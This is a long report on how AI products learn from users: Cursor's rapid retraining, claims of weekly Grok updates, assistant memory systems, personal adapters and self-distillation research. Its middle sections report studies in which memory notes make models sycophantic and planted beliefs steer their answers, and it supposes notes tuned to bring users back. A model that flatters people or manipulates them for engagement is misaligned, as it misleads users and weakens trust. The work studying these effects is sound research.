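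Cursor is also exploring versions of Composer for particular organizations or types of work. This would partly solve the problem that a convention that is correct at one company may be wrong at another, as with the American and Australian cups. But each organization produces far less data. A company that supplied 1% of Composer's traffic would take 100 times as long to fill a batch of the same size, so an hour of collection would become about four days. Cursor would have to accept a slower cycle, noisier updates or more reliance on other users' data.

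### Cursor's later models

Cursor has continued to release named versions alongside its live training, including Composer 2.5 in May 2026. Like Composer 2, it is built on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Cursor attributes the improvement over Composer 2 to more training, more complex environments and new learning methods. So even a product with a five-hour cycle gets its larger advances at least partly from releases. Live updates can adjust how an agent works, but there are still reasons to do a long training run or adopt a new base model.

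Musk's company had acquired Cursor by July, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported when the two launched Grok 4.5. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* says the model's training included trillions of tokens of Cursor data, which record how people and agents work with code. This is learning from users on a very large scale, but the company trained on the data before releasing the model. The announcement doesn't mention rewards from the new model's live use.

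According to the announcement, the training data accidentally included an earlier snapshot of Cursor's codebase, which gave Grok 4.5 an advantage of unknown size on CursorBench. Cursor has removed the snapshot from the data for later models. There is no sign that the mistake affected Composer's updates, but CursorBench is one of the automatic tests that new Composer checkpoints have to pass, and such a test is useful only if its answers stay out of the training data.

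The announcements of the next two releases describe other sources of improvement and don't mention live feedback. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.6* describes a longer training run with model-written text. Cursor had Grok 4.5 generate new examples for supervised fine-tuning and used other model-based checks to filter out bad ones. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* reports a larger base model and a longer stage of reinforcement learning, with more tasks that take many hours. Composer 2.5 remained on sale alongside Grok 4.5, and Cursor planned more models the size of Composer 2.5, but the March post remains the main public evidence for the five-hour cycle.

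### Did Grok 4.20 change every week?

Musk promised weekly updates before any of these joint models appeared. *Grok 4.2 Public Beta Live* (2026), a blog post by the Tesla accessories shop BASENOR, covers his announcement of 17 February 2026. Musk said the new model, also written Grok 4.20, could learn rapidly, and he promised improvements every week, with release notes. He asked for critical feedback. People had to select the beta themselves.

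xAI could release weekly updates by changing prompts, search tools or the app. The shop BASENOR inferred that xAI must have introduced continuous learning or rapid fine-tuning, but weekly updates don't require either. xAI's requests for feedback don't show how it uses the responses, since employees can read complaints and decide what to change without turning them into a training reward.

At least one update followed. Beta 2 arrived on 3 March, two weeks after the launch. LatestLY's *Grok 4.20 Beta 2 Update Released* lists five improvements: Grok followed instructions better, hallucinated less, displayed scientific notation more cleanly, chose better when to search for images, and showed several images more reliably. Better instruction-following may well have come from new weights, but software alone could fix how notation and images are displayed, and a revised prompt could change when the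 assistant searches. The list doesn't identify which parts of the system xAI changed or link any improvement to users' feedback.

On 18 March, Musk said that the weekly upgrades were continuing, according to BASENOR's *Grok 4.20 Is Live* (2026). Since his company changed its name, Axios and Cursor have called it SpaceXAI, while its developer documentation uses SpaceXSI. SpaceXSI's *Release Notes* (2026) for developers don't confirm the weekly upgrades. They contain one entry for Grok 4.20, dated 10 March, and no weekly entries after it. The next main Grok models in the notes are 4.5 on 8 July, 4.6 on 12 August and 4.7 on 21 September, 35 and 40 days apart.

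The developer notes are weak evidence against weekly changes in the consumer app, because they cover the API. They also omit at least one model, Grok 4.3, although Releasebot's *xAI Updates & Release Notes* (2026) includes a May announcement of new features for it on the web and on phones. Releasebot's copies, which run from mid-April to late May, contain no weekly notes for Grok 4.20 either, but its beta had probably ended by then.

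The model names are better evidence about the API. Tech Dev Notes' *xAI Docs Release Notes* (2026) recorded that the documentation listed Grok 4.20 models with the tag "0309" in late June. If the tag is a date, it refers to March 9, the day before the API launch, and developers were still being offered a version almost 16 weeks old. This suggests that the API used fixed snapshots, though the app may have worked differently.

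An outsider couldn't easily tell whether the app's model is retrained from live use by asking it the same questions every week, because the answers might change with new weights, a new system prompt or a different search result. The company would have to publish an identifier for each set of weights and explain what data it used, since weekly training on mathematics problems would change the weights without drawing on users' reactions.

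Musk's company, xAI, has made similar statements before and since. In July 2025, after Grok posted antisemitic remarks, CBS News quoted xAI as crediting X's millions of users with helping it quickly find where to update the model. In May 2026, xAI launched a coding agent called Grok Build and promised to improve "the model and product based on your feedback". Users can send bug reports and reactions to the team with a command in Grok Build. Both statements describe people finding faults and developers responding, which is useful but much less automatic than Composer's process.

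### Other assistants and coding tools

Cognition, which makes coding agents, also gave an unfinished version of SWE-1.6 to a small group of users to collect feedback for tuning its behaviour, according to *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update*. The checkpoint scored 11% higher than SWE-1.5 on a standard coding test but tended to overthink and to check its own work too much. User feedback helps show how annoying these habits are, which benchmarks don't measure well. However, Cognition collected this feedback while developing a single version, and the post doesn't describe a repeating cycle.

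*RL in Real Life*, by the investment firm Greylock, names Cursor and Cognition as early adopters of training on accepted code suggestions. This claim may be right about Cognition's completion tool, but it comes from an investor's summary, and Cognition's account of SWE-1.6 concerns a different kind of product.

Companion chatbots would have plenty of reactions to train on, since people talk to them often and may return daily. Meta and the companion company Chai have experimented with using such reactions to shape replies, but no companion product appears to have a documented cycle as short as Composer's. No general assistant appears to have one either. OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to train an ordinary release of GPT-4o, and its GPT-5 router is trained continuously but doesn't write the answers.

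Coding tools probably came first because their users react quickly to a specific piece of work, and the company that provides a suggestion can also see what happens to it. A general assistant has enough traffic for large training batches, but its developer rarely learns whether someone followed its medical advice or sent the letter it wrote.

The table compares the products based on public evidence. "Not disclosed" means the company has not made the detail clear in the accounts above.

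| Product | What the company updates | Signal | Interval | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab, September 2025 | Weights of the completion model | Accepted and rejected suggestions | 1.5 to 2 hours | Shared model for Tab users |
| Cursor Composer, March 2026 | All the agent's weights | Responses to its work, including its edits | As little as 5 hours | Shared model for users of Auto |
| Grok 4.20 beta, February to March 2026 | Not disclosed | Musk asked for critical feedback, but its use is not disclosed | Weekly, according to Musk | People who selected the beta |
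| Grok 4.5 to 4.7, July to September 2026 | Weights, in named versions | Stored Cursor sessions for 4.5, along with other training data | 35 and 40 days between versions | All users of each version |
| Cognition SWE-1.6 preview | Weights, before the full release | Feedback from a small group | Not disclosed | Later users of the model |
| OpenAI's GPT-5 router, August 2025 | The router's weights, not those of the answering models | Signals from use, such as switching models | Described as continuous | ChatGPT users whose requests it routes |

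## Do memory and personalization amount to learning from the user?

ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all use persistent memory to carry information from one conversation into later ones. This memory can change an assistant's answers from one message to the next while its weights stay the same. No large general assistant appears to be retrained on conversations every few hours, as Cursor's Composer is.

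### How does a memory reach the next prompt?

Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MemSyco-Bench*, write the process as three steps:

M = Extract(D)

R = Retrieve(q, M)

y = G(q, R)

The software extracts notes from the record of past conversations. When a new request arrives, the software picks the notes that seem related, and the model writes a reply from the request and those notes. Only the model has weights that training could adjust, and none of these three steps adjusts them.

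Some products have skipped the selection step. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that assistants usually put a fixed set of notes into the system prompt at the start of every conversation. Its evidence is system prompts that users extracted from the products, all of which have since changed.

ChatGPT's first memory feature, from April 2024, was a list of saved notes. OpenAI's *Dreaming* explains that ChatGPT wrote notes only during conversations and relied on strong cues, such as a request to remember a trip to Singapore in July. The notes also went out of date, so ChatGPT could still recommend restaurants in Singapore after the user had flown home. A post on OpenAI's forum, *ChatGPT can now reference all past conversations* (2025), dates the next change to 10 April 2025. From then on, a background process that OpenAI calls "dreaming" also drew on old chats and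 compiled notes from them without the user asking.

A redesign followed on 4 June 2026, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI is improving how ChatGPT's memory works* (2026). The background process now updates notes as time passes, for example by changing a planned trip to a past one, and users can read and correct a summary of what it has compiled. The current help page, OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, lists past chats, saved notes, the user's standing instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail as possible sources. ChatGPT searches them only when the extra context is likely to help. It may list the sources it used below an answer, though the list can be incomplete.

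Claude's memory at first worked more like a search engine. In September 2025 the programmer Simon Willison asked Claude to list its tools and found one that searched old conversations and one that fetched recent ones. Users could see each search as it happened. According to the unofficial guide mythos.one, Claude also had a summary of the user's chats that the software refreshed every 24 hours, and the present version is a set of separate entries that Claude can change during a chat. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* confirms that the company has moved users to a new system and that it gave them until 9 September 2026 to export their old memory. The new system is on by default for individual users. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* adds that Claude never stores some facts, including criminal history and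 immigration status.

Gemini can draw on the large amount of information Google already holds about many of its users. On 14 January, Woodward's *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* (2026) announced a US beta that connects the assistant to Gmail, Photos, YouTube and Search if the user agrees. According to Google's *Personal Intelligence*, Gemini determines for each prompt whether past chats, custom instructions or connected apps could help. The feature reached Gemini Live, the spoken version, in June, according to Android Authority's *Gemini Live just got more personal with a memory upgrade* (2026).

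### A correction on Monday, an answer on Tuesday

Suppose that on Monday a woman asks an assistant to convert two cups of milk to millilitres, and it answers 500. She replies that her recipes are American, so the answer should be 474. The software saves a note that she uses American recipes and that one cup is 237 ml. On Tuesday she opens a new conversation and asks how many millilitres of stock there are in three cups. The software includes the note in the prompt, and the model answers 711. Given only her question, it might well have answered 750. The model's weights are the same on both days, and it may still answer 750 if a stranger asks the same question on Tuesday.

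The note can also be available before Tuesday. Syracuse University's *Claude has a memory. Here's how to use it* says that Claude's memory updates immediately when a user explicitly asks it to remember something.

Tuesday's answer may still be wrong, because the software may not save the correction or may not retrieve it. It may also retrieve both the correction and an older, contradictory note, perhaps from the year she lived in Sydney and used 250-millilitre cups. Xiang and colleagues tested such cases with simulated users who changed a preference. With the small model Qwen3-8B, a memory system called A-Mem retrieved both the old and the new preference in almost 99% of cases, but the model answered correctly in only 24%. With another system, Mem0, answers were correct 53% of the time when it retrieved only the new preference and 26% when it retrieved both.

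A stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, did much better. It answered 78% of these questions correctly when it had the entire past dialogue in its input, but only 57% when it had Mem0's notes instead. Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory* (2026) reports that OpenAI's internal score for whether ChatGPT's memory stays accurate as time passes rose from 52.2% in 2025 to 75.1% in 2026.

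A correct note can also do harm when it is applied outside its scope. If the woman pastes in an Australian recipe on Wednesday, 711 millilitres is the wrong answer to the same question.

### How is a note different from a recent click?

A memory note affects an assistant through the model's input, much as a person's latest actions affect Netflix's GenPage. That makes GenPage a fairer comparison than Monolith, where a tap takes minutes to reach the weights. A note reaches the model sooner than that.

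GenPage and the assistant interpret their input in different ways. Training on many people's histories has adjusted GenPage's weights to predict what someone who abandons a thriller after ten minutes will watch next, so the model can use a new click without an explanation of what it means. The assistant applies a note such as "one cup is 237 ml" with the same general ability that it uses for any other sentence. This makes notes much more flexible, because they can express preferences that a click can't, such as "metric units for baking, but leave my grandmother's recipes alone".

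A click also usually serves as both input and training data. Ai, Tang and colleagues (2025) point out in *MemoryBench* that search engines use people's reactions in both ways. A note serves only as input, unless the company also trains later models on stored chats and memories. OpenAI may do this for personal accounts with the relevant setting left on.

Memory is also normally kept to one user's account, whereas training on one person's click slightly affects everyone. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, two accounts on the same phone keep separate memories, and people who work on a shared document don't gain access to each other's memories.

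These limits come from how companies have built memory so far, and two changes would remove them. One is to let many users share a memory. If an airline's support agents all write to a common file, a customer could insist that refunds are available for 60 days, an agent could save this as a fact, and the next thousand customers could hear it as company policy. The error would spread as widely as one from a bad training update, but after a single message and without any change to the model's weights. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) introduces a benchmark for a related risk, in which agents that maintain their own user profiles and skill files save a user's claim there and keep acting on it.

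The other change is to tune the rules for writing notes toward a score. A developer could have a model write notes after one task, give them to fresh copies of the model on n later tasks, and train the note-writer on a reward such as:

R = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n − λL

Each s is the score on a later task, L is the length of the notes, and λ sets the penalty for length. If s records whether the later code passed its tests, the model learns to write notes that help with code. If s instead records whether the user came back the next day, the model learns to write notes that bring people back, and "cheers up when asked about her sister" may score higher than "prefers metric units". After that training, the weights could stay fixed for months while the model kept writing notes to suit the chosen measure.

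OpenAI has taken a step in this direction, although its goal is usefulness. It describes tests that reward a model for correctly using what a person has said before, for example about an underwater camera, but doesn't make clear whether the reward is only used to evaluate the model or also to train it. The company's three stated aims are to carry context forward, follow preferences and stay current. None of them covers cases where it would be best for the model to ignore a memory.

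### Can notes replace new weights?

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative says that memory is not continual learning, because the weights stay fixed. Ai and colleagues define the term more broadly. They describe an assistant as f(θ, M, q), where θ is the weights, M is stored text and q is a request. Continual learning means using past feedback to choose both θ and M to reduce the system's errors on the next request. By that definition, the note about American cups counts as continual learning if it improves Tuesday's answer.

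The choice of definition matters less than whether a company that changes only M can get the benefits it would expect from changing θ. In 2025, Lambert expected that longer inputs and better retrieval would soon look the same as continual learning from the outside. Others go further and argue that these methods can replace weight updates for most practical purposes.

In their proposal, an agent finishes each task by writing a few short notes that will be in every later prompt, along with longer documentation that it can open when needed. They argue that this avoids catastrophic forgetting, because the agent's weights don't change, and that the notes won't soon run out of room. If a model accepts a million tokens and keeps half of them free for the work, notes that grow by 5,000 tokens a day will fit for 100 days. Anthropic's Opus models came out 42 to 70 days apart in 2026, so a more capable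 successor would arrive in time to take over the notes and condense them. The notes would add job-specific knowledge to the general ability that comes from ordinary releases.

For plain facts, the evidence supports this. Pulipaka and colleagues included 100 test cases in which a good answer required a stored memory. Claude Opus 4.5 failed to make full use of the memories in 2% of them and Gemini 3 Pro in 4%, but GPT-5.2 failed in 23%. The cases were easy in one respect, because each user had only 4 to 16 memories and all of them were in the prompt. An agent with 100 days of notes would have far more to sift through.

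Lessons about how to do a task are harder to pass on. Ai and colleagues call these procedural memory and call memory for facts declarative memory. To test both, they assembled 11 public datasets of general, legal and academic tasks in two languages. A language model playing the user commented on the system's answers to the training tasks, with comments such as "the draft omits the sentencing range". The researchers then measured the system's performance on different tasks. Human annotators had trouble telling the simulated comments from human ones.

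Systems with some form of memory mostly did better than the same model without one, so the comments helped. But none of the three specialized memory systems, A-Mem, Mem0 and MemoryOS, consistently beat plain retrieval, which just stores old exchanges and searches them. On tasks with a short request and a long answer, the model with no memory beat every system that had one. Results also fluctuated as feedback accumulated rather than improving steadily, especially in law and academic work. MemoryOS usually took more than 17 seconds to process each case into memory.

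Ai and colleagues attribute part of the problem to software that stores everything as a fact. It saves "The user disliked the last summary" as another item to look up, but doesn't turn it into a better way of writing summaries. The main experiments used a model with only 8 billion weights, and a frontier model would probably learn more from the same comments. Still, the benchmark gives little evidence that notes can already replace training for skills. Kongsilp's even smaller shopping model supports the same conclusion, since it needed nightly training as well as a written description of the job.

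The Initiative's strongest practical argument is that an operator can delete a document but can't reliably remove a pattern from the weights. Deletion is possible, but it takes more work than this implies. To remove one fact from ChatGPT, a user may have to delete the saved note, the chat where it first came up and any file that mentions it, correct the summary, and disconnect an app that contains it. Choosing "Don't mention this again" leaves the original source in place. Google likewise tells Gemini users to delete every chat that contains the information. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* predicts that businesses will adopt memory and revised instructions well before routine weight updates, because they are cheaper, easier to inspect and reversible. The newsletter calls both approaches continual learning.

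### Could each user have their own weights?

Personalization can also act on the weights without retraining the whole model. The usual method is an adapter, the kind of small add-on that Kongsilp trained every night. In its most common form, the developer leaves a large table of weights W untouched and adds the product of two thin tables:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, it contains about 67 million weights. B can have 8,192 rows and 8 columns, and A can have 8 rows and 8,192 columns, so together they contain about 131,000 weights, or 0.2% as many as W. A company could in principle keep one base model and a separate B and A for every customer.

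An assistant with a personal adapter would pick up habits that are hard to describe in a note, such as the rhythm of someone's emails. Jain, Park and colleagues describe an earlier study in which Jones and others fine-tuned language models on individuals' social media data. Many participants found the results creepy, invasive or uncanny.

The documentation for ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini describes personalization only through the input, and none of the three appears to offer individuals an adapter trained on their own conversations. Cost is one likely reason. If each adapter had 50 million weights and took up 100 megabytes, adapters for 100 million users would need 10 petabytes, whereas 2,000 tokens of notes per user would need less than one terabyte. The machines would also have to apply different weights to requests that they now process together. An adapter fits only the base model it was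 trained on, so the company would have to retrain every adapter at each release, while notes in plain English carry over to the next model unchanged.

Even if storage were free, one person supplies very little to train on. The 38 students whom Jain and colleagues followed sent an average of 90 messages in two weeks. If they rated replies as rarely as BlenderBot 3's users did, each would cast four or five votes in that time. Adapters make more sense for an organization because it has more data and more repetition. Gradient Flow counts more than 20 startups whose business depends on some form of learning from use. Several aim to build the information a company looks up most often into the system itself, so that the model doesn't have to reread it in every session.

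### Does memory make an assistant more agreeable?

A model with fixed weights can still behave differently when its prompt includes notes about a particular person, and testers examine it without those notes. Sycophancy is the best-studied example. After withdrawing the flattering version of GPT-4o in 2025, OpenAI said that memory had made the effects of sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence that memory increased sycophancy broadly.

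*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) is the study closest to ordinary use. For two weeks, 38 participants at US colleges used a chatbot running GPT 4.1 Mini for whatever they would normally have asked an assistant. The researchers then gave five models ten personal dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. In all ten, the forum had decided that the person asking had behaved badly. Another model, GPT-4o, classified a reply as sycophantic if it gave no hint that the user had done something wrong. It agreed with the majority of three human annotators 81.5% of the time.

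Each model answered with no context, with a participant's full chat history, and with a memory profile that software had distilled from that history. The analysis scored each reply as 0 or 1, so its estimates can be read as percentage points.

| Model | Sycophantic replies with no context | Change with full chat history | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
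| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | Not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |

For the first three models, a short profile had a much larger effect than the conversations from which it was made, so the amount of information about the user can't explain the effect. Jain and colleagues suspect that the instruction to personalize that accompanied the profile was the cause. If they are right, a company could reduce the effect by rewording the prompt. Some of the change also has nothing to do with the user. When the researchers filled the input with unrelated conversations of the same length, sycophancy still rose by 15 points for Llama 4 Scout and 9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

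The team also looked for a subtler effect, in which a model slants its explanations toward the user's politics. Participants rated how closely explanations of ten policy topics matched their own views, without knowing which ones the model had written with access to their chat history. Access to the history made no significant difference by itself, but the ratings rose by roughly a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale when the model could accurately infer the participant's politics.

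Two benchmarks from 2026 test models harder by planting a memory that suggests a wrong answer. In the benchmark by Xiang and colleagues, a user might mention that her school taught her the Great Wall is visible from space, and later ask a neutral question about it. DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave answers matching such beliefs 18.7% of the time with no memory, and between 32% and 43% of the time with seven different memory systems. Its accuracy fell from 74% without memory to between 56% and 63% with it. Simply leaving the old dialogue in the input raised the rate of matching answers to 33%, so most of the increase here came from the planted belief itself rather than from how the software stored it.

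Pulipaka and colleagues report far higher rates. Across 18 models, the median failure rate on 200 sycophancy cases was almost 98%, and the best model, GPT-5.2, failed in 59%. The cases are much harder than typical ones, because the researchers used an automated search to find combinations of notes and questions that made models fail. They also ran each case three times and counted it as failed if any reply was bad. If the replies were independent, a rate of 59% could mean that as few as 26% of individual replies were bad, because 1 − 0.74³ ≈ 0.59. For the median model, the equivalent figure is 72%. Switching memory off reduced the failures substantially but did not eliminate them, which suggests that the notes amplified a tendency the models already had.

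Reducing the effect without losing the benefit of memory has proved difficult. Pulipaka and colleagues passed on only notes that closely resembled the question. At the strictest setting, sycophancy failures fell from 88% to 14%, but the models missed useful memories in 97% of the cases that needed them. Xiang and colleagues instructed models to use memory with caution, which helped when a memory conflicted with evidence but reduced performance on legitimate personalization by 13 to 21 points. Asking the model "Are you sure?" mostly made things worse.

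These findings are compatible with OpenAI's cautious statement. The benchmarks show that a stored belief can lead a model toward a wrong answer, and Jain's study shows that ordinary chats can have a similar effect, but neither establishes how often this happens to the millions of people who use memory. All three teams built their own memory set-ups, and the commercial models they tested are now about a year old or more. The results for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 also suggest that developers can reduce this tendency through training.

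None of these experiments trained a model on the user's reactions. Earlier training had already inclined the models to agree with people, and the notes showed them what to agree with. This weakens Lambert's suggestion that memory is a safe substitute for a rapid training loop, although one person's notes can't make the assistant more flattering to anyone else.

### When a chat feeds a recommender

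Conversations with an assistant can also be used by another system that does optimize a measure. Meta announced in October 2025 that, from 16 December, it would use people's conversations with its AI to personalize posts and advertisements on apps such as Facebook and Instagram. In Meta's example, someone who chats about hiking might then see hiking groups, friends' posts about trails, and ads for boots. Meta said it would not use conversations about sensitive subjects such as religion, health or politics to choose ads. The change did not at first apply in the European Union, the United Kingdom or South Korea.

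If a recommender uses a person's chats with an assistant, those chats can affect recommendations as quickly as activity in the feed does, however often the assistant itself is updated. If the system treats a remark about hiking like a "like" on a hiking page, the remark can change the next posts the person sees by becoming part of the recommender's input. If the person then taps on an ad for boots, the tap can become a training example for a model that predicts taps. People also tell an assistant things they wouldn't reveal by scrolling, so the recommender may get much better information about them than it could from the feed alone.

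Data also flows from recommender platforms to assistants. Jain and colleagues note that the Meta AI app tailors its replies using activity on Facebook and Instagram, and Gemini can draw on what someone has watched on YouTube. A feed can influence a person's interests, the assistant can take up those interests in conversation, and at Meta the conversation can then affect what the feed shows next. This loop can run as fast as the feed updates, even if the assistant's weights never change.

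## Can a language model keep learning from conversations after release?

A language model can learn from conversations through updates to its weights as well as its notes, and several research groups showed in 2026 that such weight updates can improve the model. The main technical obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new conversations can damage unrelated abilities.

### Why does new training erase old abilities?

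When someone skips a video, a recommender's training adjusts that video's embedding and leaves other videos' embeddings unchanged. A language model, by contrast, uses largely the same weights for kitchen measurements and French grammar, so training it on one can make it worse at the other. *A Brief Introduction to Continual Learning* explains that training on a new task counts only the errors on that task, so the weights can change in ways that ruin performance on an old one.

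Suppose a model has two weights, a and b, both equal to 1. It does the old task correctly if a + b = 2 and the new task if a = 3. Training on the new task alone raises a to 3 and leaves b at 1, so the sum becomes 4 and the model fails the old task. The values a = 3 and b = −1 would work for both tasks, but no example of the new task pushes b toward −1. Old examples would, which is why Netflix includes older data in its recommender's daily updates. This is harder for a general assistant because nobody can include an example of everything it does. Freezing the weights prevents forgetting but also prevents learning, a trade-off that researchers call the stability–plasticity dilemma.

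*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) measured forgetting in Qwen3-8B, a small open model. The researchers trained it in three rounds on facts that had changed between monthly copies of Wikipedia, and also tested it on facts that had stayed the same. They used the F1 score, which measures how well an answer matches the correct one on a scale from 0 to 1. With one training method, the score on the unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 after the first round to 0.15 after the third, even though the method was meant to limit forgetting by keeping the model close to its earlier behaviour.

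### Learning from the user's next message

People rarely write example answers for an assistant, but they often tell it what was wrong, and the model can then usually do better. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter et al., 2026) uses this ability to produce training data. The model re-evaluates its original answer after seeing the user's reply. Training then moves the model toward behaving as it would with the reply, even when it doesn't have it.

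In one of their examples, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only a yes or a no. The model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user complains. Call the conversation up to the question x, the answer y and the user's next message o. The software first computes the probability that the model gave each token of y when it had seen only x. It then adds o to the input, with an instruction to use this future message as guidance, and computes the probabilities of the same tokens again. The training signal for the token in position i is:

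Aᵢ = log [π(yᵢ | x, o, y₍<ᵢ₎) / π(yᵢ | x, y₍<ᵢ₎)]

Here π is the model and y₍<ᵢ₎ is the part of the answer before that token. Suppose the comma after "YES" had a probability of 0.5 before the complaint and 0.05 with the complaint in view. The comma's signal is then ln(0.05/0.5), or about −2.3, so training makes it less likely. If "YES" goes from 0.8 to 0.9, its signal is slightly positive, about +0.12. The model therefore learns to keep "YES" and drop the rest of the sentence, a distinction it couldn't learn from a thumbs-down on the whole answer.

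The signal takes the place of the reward R in the policy-gradient formula behind Cursor Tab, except that each token gets its own score. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, on average, this gives the same update as minimizing:

L = Σᵢ KL( π(· | x, y₍<ᵢ₎) ‖ π̄(· | x, o, y₍<ᵢ₎) )

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are and is zero when they are identical. The bar over the second π means that training treats those probabilities as a fixed target. The model never has to write a corrected answer. Researchers call the technique self-distillation because it trains the model without the extra information to match the same model with it.

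No company has to design a reward for this method, but it still trains the model toward an objective. If the model weighs the user's reply according to Bayes' rule, the log-ratio for a whole answer measures how much more likely that reply is after this answer than after a typical one. If users also choose their replies according to how satisfied they are, the average log-ratio equals the user's hidden reward for the answer, minus a normalizing term. Under these two assumptions, which Kleine Buening and colleagues call idealized, the training objective is to satisfy the user who wrote the reply.

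### What did the model gain, and what did it lose?

The training data came from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. The team mainly used about 3% of it, filtered to favour conversations in which users complain or ask for changes. This subset had 14,000 conversations in which the user had replied to an answer, which yielded about 50,000 examples. The training was off-policy because it used stored logs of answers written by other models.

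The table shows the scores of four small models before and after training. AlpacaEval measures how often a judge model rates the tested model's reply above a reference reply, IFEval measures how often the model follows instructions that software can check, and MMLU-Pro tests academic knowledge. The other two columns show scores on difficult prompts from the Arena-Hard benchmark. Olmo3-7B appears twice because the team tested two stages of its post-training.

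| Model | AlpacaEval | IFEval | Maths and coding | Creative writing | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 | 8.0 → 7.9 | 58.1 → 58.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 13.7 → 16.2 | 62.5 → 63.3 |
| Olmo3-7B, earlier stage | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 | 1.4 → 1.4 | 23.7 → 24.0 |
| Olmo3-7B, later stage | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 | 8.2 → 10.0 | 28.4 → 28.7 |

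Most of the gains are small. IFEval has 541 prompts, so Qwen3-8B's improvement of 1.1 points means it followed about six more prompts correctly. Qwen3-4B had the largest gain, 8.2 points on AlpacaEval, but got slightly worse at maths and coding. When trained on an unfiltered WildChat sample of the same size, Qwen3-8B gained 1.4 points on AlpacaEval instead of 2.6 and lost 0.6 points on maths and coding.

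The lack of serious damage is more impressive than the gains. Qwen3-8B's scores on three further tests of truthfulness and common sense didn't change beyond statistical error. By comparison, when the team trained Qwen3-4B just to imitate the stored answers, its AlpacaEval score halved to 18.9 and its MMLU-Pro score fell from 58.1 to 51.2. Forgetting doesn't explain the whole drop, because older and weaker models had written some of the answers. None of the tests measured whether a model still refused harmful requests, although Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that the method can't distinguish a well-meaning user from one steering the model toward unsafe behaviour.

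The team also tested personalization, using language models to simulate the users. After 50 exchanges with a user who wanted short, casual, beginner-friendly answers, a judge preferred the trained Qwen3-4B's replies to the original model's in over 85% of comparisons. When the user's preferences reversed after 250 exchanges, the model adapted to the new ones. In another run, Qwen3-8B learned three compatible preferences one after another, over 500 exchanges each, and kept the earlier ones.

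At the pace of the students in Jain and colleagues' study, a user would reach 50 exchanges in about eight days, so personal weights look more practical than they would if training depended on votes. But the simulated users commented on style after every answer, which real people don't do, and in the first experiment the same model simulated the user and judged the results.

### Turning notes into weights

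*Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (Dong, Ye and colleagues, 2026) uses almost the same objective, but replaces the user's message with notes the model has written about its own past attempts. The experiments involved no users. Qwen models played two text games without being given the rules. In Frozen Lake, the player crosses a three-by-three grid with two holes, and in Sokoban, the player pushes a box onto a target.

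The model plays a few dozen games and writes notes containing general lessons about the rules and how to win. It is then trained on positions from other games. It chooses its moves without the notes, and the training adjusts its probabilities toward those of a frozen copy that has them. The updated model plays again and writes new notes, and the cycle repeats. The company's servers need only the records of the games, so in a real product they wouldn't need access to the user's computer.

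Qwen3-1.7B won 7.3% of Frozen Lake games at first, 23.8% with the notes in its input, and 31.1% after training moved the lessons into its weights. Raw records of past games were much less useful than notes. In Sokoban, a larger Qwen model won 7.5% of games without help, 7.8% after training with raw records, and 21.4% after training with notes. Notes from a stronger model helped Qwen3-1.7B less than its own notes did, perhaps because they described strategies it couldn't carry out.

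The team tested Qwen3-1.7B on IFEval during training to check for forgetting. The score stayed close to the original when the model trained on its own moves, but clearly declined when it imitated moves written by the copy with the notes. Training on a model's own outputs thus seems to protect old abilities as well as teach new ones. These results suggest that what a model keeps in memory can later be trained into its weights, so memory need not be a substitute for updating them. But feedback from users is less reliable than feedback from a game, which always shows correctly whether the player fell into a hole.

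### Which corrections should apply to everyone?

The hindsight method puts every correction into weights that all users share, so a correction asking for American cups could make the assistant use them for Australians too. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes SLIFT, a system meant to limit each correction to the cases where it applies. SLIFT splits a user's message into separate points and compares each with the original request.

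A point that every fully correct answer must satisfy is a Fix. If an assistant converts two American cups into 484 millilitres, the correction to 474 is a Fix because the arithmetic was wrong. A point that only some correct answers satisfy, such as a wish for rounded figures, is a Spec. Anything that gives no reliable guidance about the original request, such as a new question about pudding, is Null. For Qwen3-8B, 19% of the points in real users' feedback were classified as Fix, 43% as Spec and 38% as Null, so only about a fifth supported changing the model's default behaviour.

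SLIFT trains two adapters on a fixed base model. The first learns the Fixes by hindsight self-distillation, with an extra term that penalizes it for moving away from the original model:

L = KL(new ‖ hindsight) + λ · KL(new ‖ original)

A larger λ increases stability and reduces learning. The second adapter takes the request and the first adapter's answer as input, then either leaves the answer unchanged or suggests a refinement. The system learns nothing from null points.

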